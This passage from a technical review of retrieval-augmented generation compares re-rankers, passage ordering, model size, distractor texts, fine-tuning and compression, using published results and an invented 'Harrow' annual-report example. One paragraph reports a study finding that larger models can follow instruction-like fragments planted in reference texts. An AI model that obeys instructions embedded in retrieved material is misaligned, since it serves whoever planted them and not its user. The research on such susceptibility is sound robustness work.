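Better rankings did not reliably produce better answers. Averaged over the re-rankers, answers improved most for the InternLM and Qwen models and only a little for DeepSeek's. But Chen and colleagues report that answers were often worse than with the plain search results, even when the re-ranker had placed the relevant passages in the top ten. They attribute this to the models' limited reasoning, especially on questions that combine two abstracts. Limited reasoning could explain why better passages did not improve the answers, but not why the answers got worse, because the same models did better with the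 plain results. The re-ranked lists must have been worse in some way that a count of relevant passages does not capture. For example, they may have filled the remaining places with more convincing distractors, as stronger search methods did in the tests by Cuconasu and colleagues.

### Why re-ranking can make the list worse

A cross-encoder learns to judge relevance from examples, often web searches paired with the pages that answer them. Its scores may be little better than guesses on text unlike its training data, such as abstracts full of drug names or tables of figures. This problem is usually called domain mismatch.

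Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *SciRet*, report what looks like a severe case of re-ranking making results worse. They searched titles and abstracts of papers on COVID-19 and related diseases, then re-ranked the results with a small cross-encoder trained on web searches. The share of relevant passages in the top five fell from 0.600 to 0.404 in a collection of 1,000 papers, and it fell to 0.368 in a collection of 5,000. They attribute the drop to domain mismatch.

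The test by Apurba and colleagues could not have shown that the re-ranker improved on the search, because they had no human judgements of relevance and counted the search's own top three passages as the relevant ones. The search's top five always contains all three, so it gets the highest possible score, 3/5 = 0.600, which a re-ranker could match but not beat. The re-ranker's score of 0.404 means that about two of the three passages stayed in its top five. This shows only how far its ranking differed from the search's, and the re-ranker's may have been better. The test also used only 15 questions.

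Bal and Puhan used the same re-ranker in their biomedical test, where a language model judged relevance. Keeping the best ten of 30 candidates raised precision, the share of supplied passages that were relevant, from 0.809 to 0.852. Recall, which measures whether the passages held all the information needed, fell from 0.887 to 0.852. Confidence intervals overlap for both, and the score for whether answers addressed the question barely changed, from 0.695 to 0.701. The web-trained re-ranker therefore made little difference on medical text.

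Tables give better evidence of mismatch. Strich and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer questions from four datasets, using ten documents from each kind of search. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, except on FinQA, where they measure whether the numbers match.

| Question set | Embedding search | With re-ranker | Embedding search plus BM25 | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
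| General knowledge (HotpotQA) | 37.1 | 36.1 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| Wikipedia tables (FeTaQA) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| Company reports (FinQA) | 47.8 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 72.9 |
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 47.2 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 54.5 |

The re-ranker helped on one of the four datasets. Adding keyword search helped on all four, and it helped more than the re-ranker even on FinQA. Re-ranking could not have helped much on the Wikipedia tables, because plain search already did as well as the gold documents.

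In a second experiment, on 2,000 questions from each set, Strich and colleagues retrieved up to 100 documents and re-ranked them down to ten. Rankings generally improved, but answers improved meaningfully only on HotpotQA and FinQA. On FinQA, whose documents mix text and tables, one re-ranker helped and the other, trained on web searches, did not. Strich and colleagues suggest that the web-trained model had not learned to process such documents, and note that the successful one was trained on FinQA samples. Their test questions came from FinQA's training split, so the successful re-ranker may have been trained on some of the same material. Its gain would probably be smaller on new company reports.

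A re-ranker can also fail because it doesn't receive enough of the document. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) compares re-rankers on long German documents, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top. A strong embedding search scored 0.550 on its own. When Voyage Rerank 3, a commercial product, re-ranked the search results, it scored 0.455 with the first 1,024 tokens of each document and 0.656 with the first 8,192. Six other re-rankers also scored below the search alone with the shorter input and above it with the longer one. The passage that makes a long document relevant often lies beyond the cut, so a builder should check the length limit before blaming the re-ranker's training. A 700-token Harrow page fits within 1,024 tokens, but a whole chapter might not.

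The choice of re-ranker matters even with shorter text. On three collections split into 2,000-token chunks, the open model bge-reranker-v2-m3 ranked passages worse than the initial search on two, while the commercial re-rankers matched or beat the initial search on all three.

Giving a re-ranker more candidates can also make answers worse. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), answers generally improved as the number of re-ranked documents rose from ten, but got worse beyond 30 documents on one question set and beyond 40 on another. The paper suggests this happened because its re-ranker processes all the documents in one input, which becomes too long. Strich and colleagues found that gains in answer quality mostly levelled off at 30 candidates.

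When a cross-encoder scores each passage separately, extra candidates don't lengthen its input, but they can still push the right passage out of the top five. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of scoring higher than the right one. Among 100 candidates, about one irrelevant passage will outrank the right one, which almost certainly stays in the top five. Among 300, about three will, and the right passage stays in the top five about 82% of the time. Among 1,000, about ten will, and it stays only 3% of the time. Meanwhile, the benefit of a deeper list shrinks, because the first search has usually found the right passage long before rank 1,000. This calculation assumes independent mistakes at a fixed rate, and a good re-ranker would make fewer of them.

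### Best first, best last or in document order

A pipeline can order the retrieved passages with the most relevant first, with the most relevant last, or as they appeared in the original document. Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the first two in *U-NIAH*. They hid facts about an invented school of magic in long texts, so that models could not answer from memory. Some questions needed 3, 7 or 15 separate facts. In some runs they filled half or all of the remaining context window with lower-ranked chunks. They found that performance was lower with the most relevant passages last than with them first.

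How this result applies to a builder's system depends on where the question sits in the prompt. Reversing the order puts the best passage next to the question if the question follows the passages, but furthest from it if the question comes first. The formula that Xiong and colleagues give for their system lists the question before the passages. If their prompts did the same, the harmful reversed order put the best passage furthest from the question, and the result doesn't justify using the normal order when the question comes last. The comparison by Banerjee and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, since both of their lists ran from most to least relevant, each as judged by a different model.

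The case for document order is clearer when the passages come from one long text. In Laitenberger, Manning and Liu's tests on questions about books, GPT-4o scored 93.1% with the chunks in book order and 87.8% with the same budget of chunks ordered by similarity, a gap of about 12 of the 229 questions. Book order puts neighbouring chunks back together, so a pronoun is more likely to follow the name it refers to, and events appear in the order they happened. Order should matter less for a question about a single figure in a table.

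Passages retrieved from many documents have no single original order, but a pipeline can group them by document and keep each group in sequence. When Banerjee and colleagues did this with paragraphs from research papers, scores on 150 answerable questions rose by 0.04 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.05 for Nemotron and did not change for GLM-5.2. Both gains are within the margin of error. The grouped layout also added titles, abstracts and gap markers, so any gains may not come from the ordering.

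A builder can choose passages with a re-ranker and then order them separately by page number. For the Harrow question, the pipeline would send the re-ranker's top five passages in page order (12, 27, 41, 63 and 80).

### Checking whether a re-ranker earns its time

The most a re-ranker can add to coverage is visible in the search log before anyone installs one:

coverage after re-ranking = P(evidence among the candidates) × P(re-ranker keeps it, given that it is there)

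In the invented Harrow test of 300 questions, the search placed the right page in its top five for 90% of questions and in its top twenty for 96%. When the right page is among those twenty, a re-ranker that picks five of them must keep it at least 0.90/0.96 = 94% of the time to match the search's own top five. If it keeps the page 98% of the time, the model receives the right page for 94% of questions and accuracy rises from 74.8% to 77.7%, provided that the re-ranker's five pages distract the model no more than the search's five did. If it keeps the page only 90% of the time, accuracy falls to 72.2%. A perfect re-ranker would reach 79.1%.

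Sending the search's top ten pages instead would give 75.8%, cost 3.5 cents more per question and require no new software. Adding keyword search is also simple, and it beat the re-ranker on every question set in the main comparison by Strich and colleagues. A re-ranker is therefore most useful when the right page is often among the candidates but ranked too low to be sent, and when sending more pages is too expensive or makes the model's answers worse.

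Re-ranking can add a substantial delay. Strich and colleagues measured running times two to four times those of plain retrieval. In *SciRerankBench*, scoring 100 candidates took 1.3 seconds per question with MiniLM, a small model, about 3.5 seconds with two mid-sized cross-encoders, and 11 seconds with MXBAI, one of the most accurate. Prompting a large language model to rank the passages took about two minutes per question, and Chen and colleagues left this method out of the full test. Because scoring time is proportional to the number of candidates, scoring 30 instead of 100 should cut these times by about two-thirds.

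Strich and colleagues recommend a re-ranker only if it has been trained on the builder's own kind of data and speed is not the main concern. That is a reasonable default, but a builder can test the question directly with three runs on the same questions, each sending five pages:

1. The search's top five, sorted by page number.
2. The re-ranker's top five, sorted by page number.
3. The re-ranker's top five, in the re-ranker's order.

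The difference between runs 1 and 2 is the effect of choosing different pages, and the difference between runs 2 and 3 is the effect of order.

Coverage is easier to check than accuracy because it requires the marked pages but no generated answers, and it takes fewer questions. If the re-ranker brings the right page into the top five for 5% of questions and pushes it out for 1%, detecting that 4-point gain takes about 290 questions, so the firm's 300 are enough. If the re-ranker also turns 6% of answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, detecting the 3-point gain in accuracy takes about 780. The firm should therefore check coverage first, and write the other 480 questions only if the re-ranker passes.

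## Why small and large models respond differently

Weaker models tend to do better with a few retrieved sections than with a long input, while the strongest often do better when they read everything. In the VELD-QA results of Sourati and colleagues, the five models that scored 74% or less on gold pages did better with retrieved sections, and the four that scored 76% or more did better with the long input.

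Earlier studies found the same split. On *LongBench v2* (2024), a benchmark of long documents, Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 retrieved tokens than with its full window of 128,000, while GPT-4o's best score with retrieval was 0.6 points below its score without it. Chen and colleagues also found the split in LaRA, a 2025 benchmark. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) places the split between open and closed models and describes retrieval as a stopgap for models that struggle with long sequences.

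These comparisons mix several things together. The stronger models are usually larger, but they are also newer, and their developers trained them differently.

### Ten models and a school of magic

Xiong and colleagues compared models of different sizes most directly in their March 2025 test with the invented school of magic. Ten models answered questions that needed 3, 7 or 15 facts from a text of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. One question, for example, asks for the seven colours of a magical rainbow, each stated in a separate sentence. Each model read either the whole text or the top 5, 10 or 20 600-token chunks, depending on how many facts the question needed. Another model graded each answer 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10.

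The table gives average grades on the three-fact question, which asks for the ingredients of a pizza.

| Model | Full input, up to 16K tokens | Retrieval | Full input, 16–32K | Retrieval | Full input, 32–64K | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

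The three models scored almost the same with retrieval. The two small models lost nearly two points as the text grew when they were given the full input, while the large one lost 0.4.

On the seven-fact question, retrieval lowered the larger model's score much more than the smaller model's. At 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.7 with the full input and 7.3 with retrieval, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.2 and 6.9. The search often missed one of the seven facts, which held both models to about the same grade. In this test, points lost by selecting passages were mostly due to the search, while points lost on long inputs were mostly due to the model.

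Xiong and colleagues summarise their results with an 82.58% win rate for retrieval, but they count ties as wins, so retrieval wins even when a strong model scores 10 both ways. This makes the win rate a poor measure of how much retrieval helps. The average grades were closer than that rate suggests, at 9.04 with retrieval and 8.67 with the full input. On a harder version of the test, the averages were nearly equal, at 8.04 and 8.01, but retrieval still had a win rate of about 70%.

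In that harder version, the answer was a list of 15 first-year courses scattered through longer passages, some of which were split by chunking. In half the runs, the surrounding text described very similar courses for older students and at a rival school. Retrieval's win rate rose from 57.4% on the shortest inputs to 92.7% on the longest. However, part of that rise comes from the absence of the two DeepSeek models, which were not tested above 64,000 tokens. Retrieval had hurt one of them more than any other model.

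Xiong and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are more easily misled by similar-looking passages. DeepSeek-R1's scores fit this conclusion. Among the similar courses it scored 9.3 to 9.7 with the full input and only 5.7 to 6.7 with retrieval, while among unrelated essays retrieval lowered its score by less than a point on average. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, did better with retrieval in seven of the eight combinations of length and surrounding text, so the finding rests on DeepSeek-R1 alone.

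The main comparison also uses only six questions, repeated at many lengths and positions, and nearly all its models date from 2024 and early 2025. The gap between small and large models is too wide to be due to chance, even with so few questions, but the lengths at which models start to fail have probably changed since then.

### Four explanations

Retrieved text can only add what a model doesn't know, and Pandey's tests showed that small models know the answers to fewer questions. If retrieval corrects half of a model's wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones, the formula gives a net gain of 38 percentage points for a small model that knows 20% of the answers and 8 points for a large one that knows 70%.

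Some evidence supports the assumption that both models correct about the same share of their errors. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave eight retrieved chunks to Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Across these sizes, retrieval from the smallest collection corrected 16.2% to 20.6% of the questions from Natural Questions that each model had got wrong without retrieval.

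The simplest reading of the pizza question is that small models use less of a long input, since their grades fell with length while the large model's barely moved. The length tests by Du and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B lost far more than GPT-4o, support this reading. Xiong and colleagues also found the effect in retrieval. When they filled half of the remaining window with lower-ranked chunks and then all of it, the smaller models' grades dropped more between the two settings.

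Small models are more easily distracted by irrelevant text than large ones. Putting the most relevant chunks last, after a stretch of less relevant text, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's grades by 16.9% and Qwen2.5-7B's by 10.8%. The 70B and 72B models of the same two families lost 3.9% and 0.4%. As the share of irrelevant chunks rose, small and large models both invented more facts. Small models also missed more facts, while large models missed few extra ones.

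A second test makes this explanation look much weaker. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added to each question a text that a language model had written to look like useful evidence without helping to answer the question. The table gives scores on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several articles.

| Model | MultiHop-RAG, no distractor | With distractor | MuSiQue, no distractor | With distractor |
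|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.8 | 29.0 | 70.0 | 16.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best scores without the distractor but lost about 50 points on both sets when it was added, a drop similar to the 4B model's. On a third set, SealQA, Gemini lost under two points and gpt-oss-120b lost 23. How well a model resists distractors seems to depend at least as much on the combination of model and text as on model size. The two Qwen3 models are also closer in size than their names suggest, because the 30B version uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

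*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested one kind of distractor, harmless instruction-like fragments in reference texts, and found that larger models could be more likely than smaller ones to follow the fragments instead of treating them as text to read.

**A small model has had less training in answering from supplied text.** Finding an answer in a passage is a skill that training can improve, separately from what the model knows. Pandey's small models often gave replies unrelated to the supplied passage. Xiong and colleagues describe a milder failure, in which a model correctly lists all three pizza ingredients and then adds that they must be a mistake because nobody puts them on pizza. Small models were almost five times as likely as large ones to cast doubt on a correct answer in this way.

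*Noēsis* (2026) uses software to work out the answer in advance, so the model only has to report it. In this setup, a model with 2 billion parameters was as accurate on facts as larger ones. Models of that size can evidently report an answer easily, and their difficulty lies in extracting it from prose.

Ning and colleagues divided the share of previously wrong answers that retrieval corrected by the share of questions for which the retrieved chunks contained the answer. This ratio should rise with model size if larger models are simply better at using text, but it peaked at about 42% for the 1.7B and 4B models and was lower for the 14B model. The ratio is biased against the larger model, because the questions that a 14B model can't answer alone are harder than the ones a 1.7B model gets wrong. Still, it suggests that with only eight chunks, models above 1.7 billion parameters differ modestly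 in how well they use text.

The four explanations make different predictions about adding text, and some of them are opposites.

| If the small model… | From no text to a few passages | From a few passages to a long input |
|---|---|---|
| knows less | It gains more than a large model | No difference |
| uses less of a long input | No difference | It loses more |
| resists distractors worse | It gains less when the search is poor | It loses more |
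| has had less practice with supplied text | It gains less, or even loses | It probably loses more |

A small model has the most to gain from retrieval because it knows less, but it is also the most likely to use retrieved text badly because it lacks practice. If the small model above corrected only 10% of its wrong answers and spoiled half of its right ones, its gain of 38 points would become a loss of 2 (0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 50 = −2). That is roughly the difference between the small models that gained a great deal from retrieval in the tests by Misrahi and colleagues and the ones that lost in Pandey's, although poor search also contributed to the losses in Pandey's tests.

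No result in the table supports giving a small model a long input. A small model can benefit more than a large one from the first few passages, but it can also lose more when the next hundred are added.

### How much of this is size

If size were the cause, a model with 120 billion parameters should use its input better than one with 30 billion. Banerjee and colleagues ran tests on three open-weight models that can be used to check this prediction. In one version of their book-extract test, they stated both facts behind the Brandade question on separate lines and counted how often each model cited each fact. They also asked the models 200 of the news questions with the needed articles in full, with and without a request for citations.

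| Model | Cited the fact about the character | Cited the fact about the dish | News questions right, answer only | News questions right, with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Nemotron (30B) | 11.8% | 6.5% | 75.5% | 48.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B cited the needed lines about a third as often as GLM-5.2. Banerjee and colleagues don't give GLM-5.2's size, so it may be larger, which could explain the difference. Comparing GPT-OSS with Nemotron is more useful. GPT-OSS has four times as many parameters, but the two models answered the news questions equally well when they had to supply only an answer.

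Both models then lost more than 20 points when they also had to cite lines, while GLM-5.2 lost nothing. The articles were the same in both runs, so the loss can't come from difficulty reading them. Models with little training in answering and citing at once will look worse at using evidence than they are. The low citation rates therefore probably overstate how much of the input GPT-OSS fails to use, but they still matter to a builder who needs citations.

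Like the small models in the manufacturing test by Hamilton and colleagues, Nemotron did better with more text. It answered 75.5% of the news questions correctly with the full articles, 51.0% with 200 retrieved chunks and 43.5% with ten, though part of that gap comes from the difficulty of finding the right articles.

Parameter count is a rough stand-in for several traits that usually improve together. Within one family and generation, as with the two Qwen2.5 models, it predicts the response to long input quite well, but it predicts little across families. A builder who reads "use retrieval with small models" as a rule about size could easily send five passages to a small recent model that would have done better with the whole document.

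### Helping a small model

A developer may have to use a small model anyway because of price, privacy or the device it runs on. The remedies address different possible causes, so one can't replace another.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of the task, addresses its lack of practice. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B seven retrieved passages for each of 500 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model answered 32% correctly before fine-tuning and 44% after. Another model of the same size but a different design improved from 28% to 44%. In tests on scientific literature, *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) also found that fine-tuning helped small models handle partly irrelevant text better.

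The training examples and method matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on questions mixed with distractors. The table shows the model's average scores on their three retrieval question sets.

| Training | With a random document | With a distractor written to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating example answers | 34.2 | 18.4 |
| Rewards for right answers | 53.4 | 27.4 |
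| Rewards for right answers and for picking out the helpful text | 57.7 | 29.7 |

Fine-tuning the model to imitate example answers, the usual method, made it much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to forgetting earlier skills. Rewarding it for identifying the helpful text worked best of the three methods. They report large average gains from this method over eleven tasks, but most of the gains came from reasoning and other tasks outside retrieval. On the retrieval questions, it added about three points when the text was misleading and nothing when the text was random. A builder who fine-tunes should test the model on a held-out set of ordinary questions to check that it hasn't got worse at them.

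Training can also target long inputs directly. *LongR* (2026) used rewards to train a model to find and use evidence in long texts, and that model beat all the retrieval systems in the comparison. On LongBench v2, simple retrieval raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 33.0 to 34.6. Training a model this way takes far more effort than adding a search, and the trained model still has to process every token of the input.

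Compression shortens the retrieved text before the model reads it. In *From Retrieved Context to Runtime Control*, Feric, Taherin and colleagues (2026) ran Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a small computer of the kind used in robots. A separate program deleted the least important words from five or ten retrieved passages.

| Share of retrieved tokens kept | Answer quality | GPU energy per question |
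|---|---|---|
| 90% | Within noise | 1% to 13% higher |
| 30% | Within noise | 30% to 53% lower |
| 15% | 4 to 10 points lower | Lower still |

Compressing the text to 90% of its length wasted energy because the compressor used more than the shorter text saved. Compressing it to 30% also cut the time per question by 9% to 33%. Each setting had only 100 questions, so a result "within noise" could hide a change of up to five points.

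Compression made the answers cheaper to produce but did not improve them. If ten passages had been too long for these models, deleting 70% of the words should have raised their scores. Input length probably starts to reduce accuracy for models of this size well beyond ten passages. Compression might help with those longer inputs, but Feric and colleagues did not test them.

Storing the weights at 4 bits, as Pandey did, may also let a builder run a larger model on the same machine. In *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024) cut one 7B model's memory use from 28 GB to 4.2 GB with almost no loss of performance on two personalisation tasks. Models that did the tasks badly lost more performance, especially with many documents. On one task, writing a paper's title in its author's style, more than five retrieved examples made most of the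 models worse even at full precision. One of them, Zephyr, ended up scoring lower than it had with no examples.

The last remedy is to search a larger collection. Ning and colleagues started with 22 million web pages and added equal portions until they had twelve times as many. The models received eight chunks throughout. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered with an exact match, and how large the collection had to be for the model to match the next larger model using the smallest collection.

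| Qwen3 model | 22 million pages | 264 million pages | Gain | Collection needed to match the next size up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.7 | 25.1 | 8.4 | 6 times |
| 1.7B | 23.7 | 31.3 | 7.6 | 3 times |
| 4B | 28.5 | 34.9 | 6.4 | 2 times |
| 8B | 30.2 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 2 times |
| 14B | 32.5 | 37.7 | 5.2 | – |

Ning and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models benefit most, because doubling the collection lets a 4B model overtake an 8B one. The smallest model gains the most points, however, including on trivia questions. Both findings hold because the 4B model starts less than two points behind the 8B model, while the 0.6B model has seven points to make up. A builder choosing between a larger collection and a larger model should therefore consider the initial gap between the two models.

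The gains came almost entirely from the chunks containing the answer more often as the collection grew. The models used the chunks about as well as before. Growth beyond about five times the original size made no reliable difference.

This remedy works only when more relevant documents exist. A web search can always add pages, but the Harrow report has only 100. The analyst could add Harrow's results announcements and earlier reports, which may state the $48 million more plainly than the table on page 63, but they would also add similar figures from more years. Ning and colleagues used general-knowledge questions, for which extra pages mostly repeat the same fact, so their findings may not apply to a company's archive.

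### What to send to which model

Results depend on the kind of question as well as the model. On questions that depend on distant parts of a text, *LooGLE v2* (2025) found that retrieval generally lowered scores, and that using fewer chunks lowered them further. The exception was texts above 256,000 tokens with 64 or more chunks, where truncation had removed the middle of the text given to the full-input models. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of LaRA, using the full text works better for reports and papers, while retrieval is more cost-effective for novels.

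The table labels models "weaker" or "stronger" by how much they lose on longer inputs, because parameter count predicts so little across families. A builder can measure this loss on documents like the ones the system will handle. A model that loses more than about 5 points, roughly where the two groups in VELD-QA divided, counts as weaker for those documents, even if it tops a leaderboard. The table's page and chunk counts are starting points for testing, and its advice for weaker models on whole-document questions has the least evidence behind it.

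| Kind of question | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| One fact in one document, such as Harrow's research spending in 2025 | Send about five retrieved pages | Send the whole document if the provider caches it, otherwise about five pages |
| Several facts in one document | Send about ten pages, chosen to cover each part of the question | Send the whole document |
| The document as a whole, such as whether Harrow has become more cautious | Use a stronger model if possible, otherwise question each chapter separately and combine the answers | Send the whole document, or as many chunks as fit if it exceeds the window |
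| Facts scattered across a large collection | Improve the search and add documents before raising the number of chunks above ten | Send 50 chunks or more, and check how often they include every needed fact |
| General knowledge | Retrieve, but only from a collection that covers the subject well | Answer without retrieval, unless the user needs a source or recent facts |
| Questions the documents may not answer | Send a few pages with an instruction to decline if they lack the answer | Send a few pages first, and test how often the full document tempts the model into answering |
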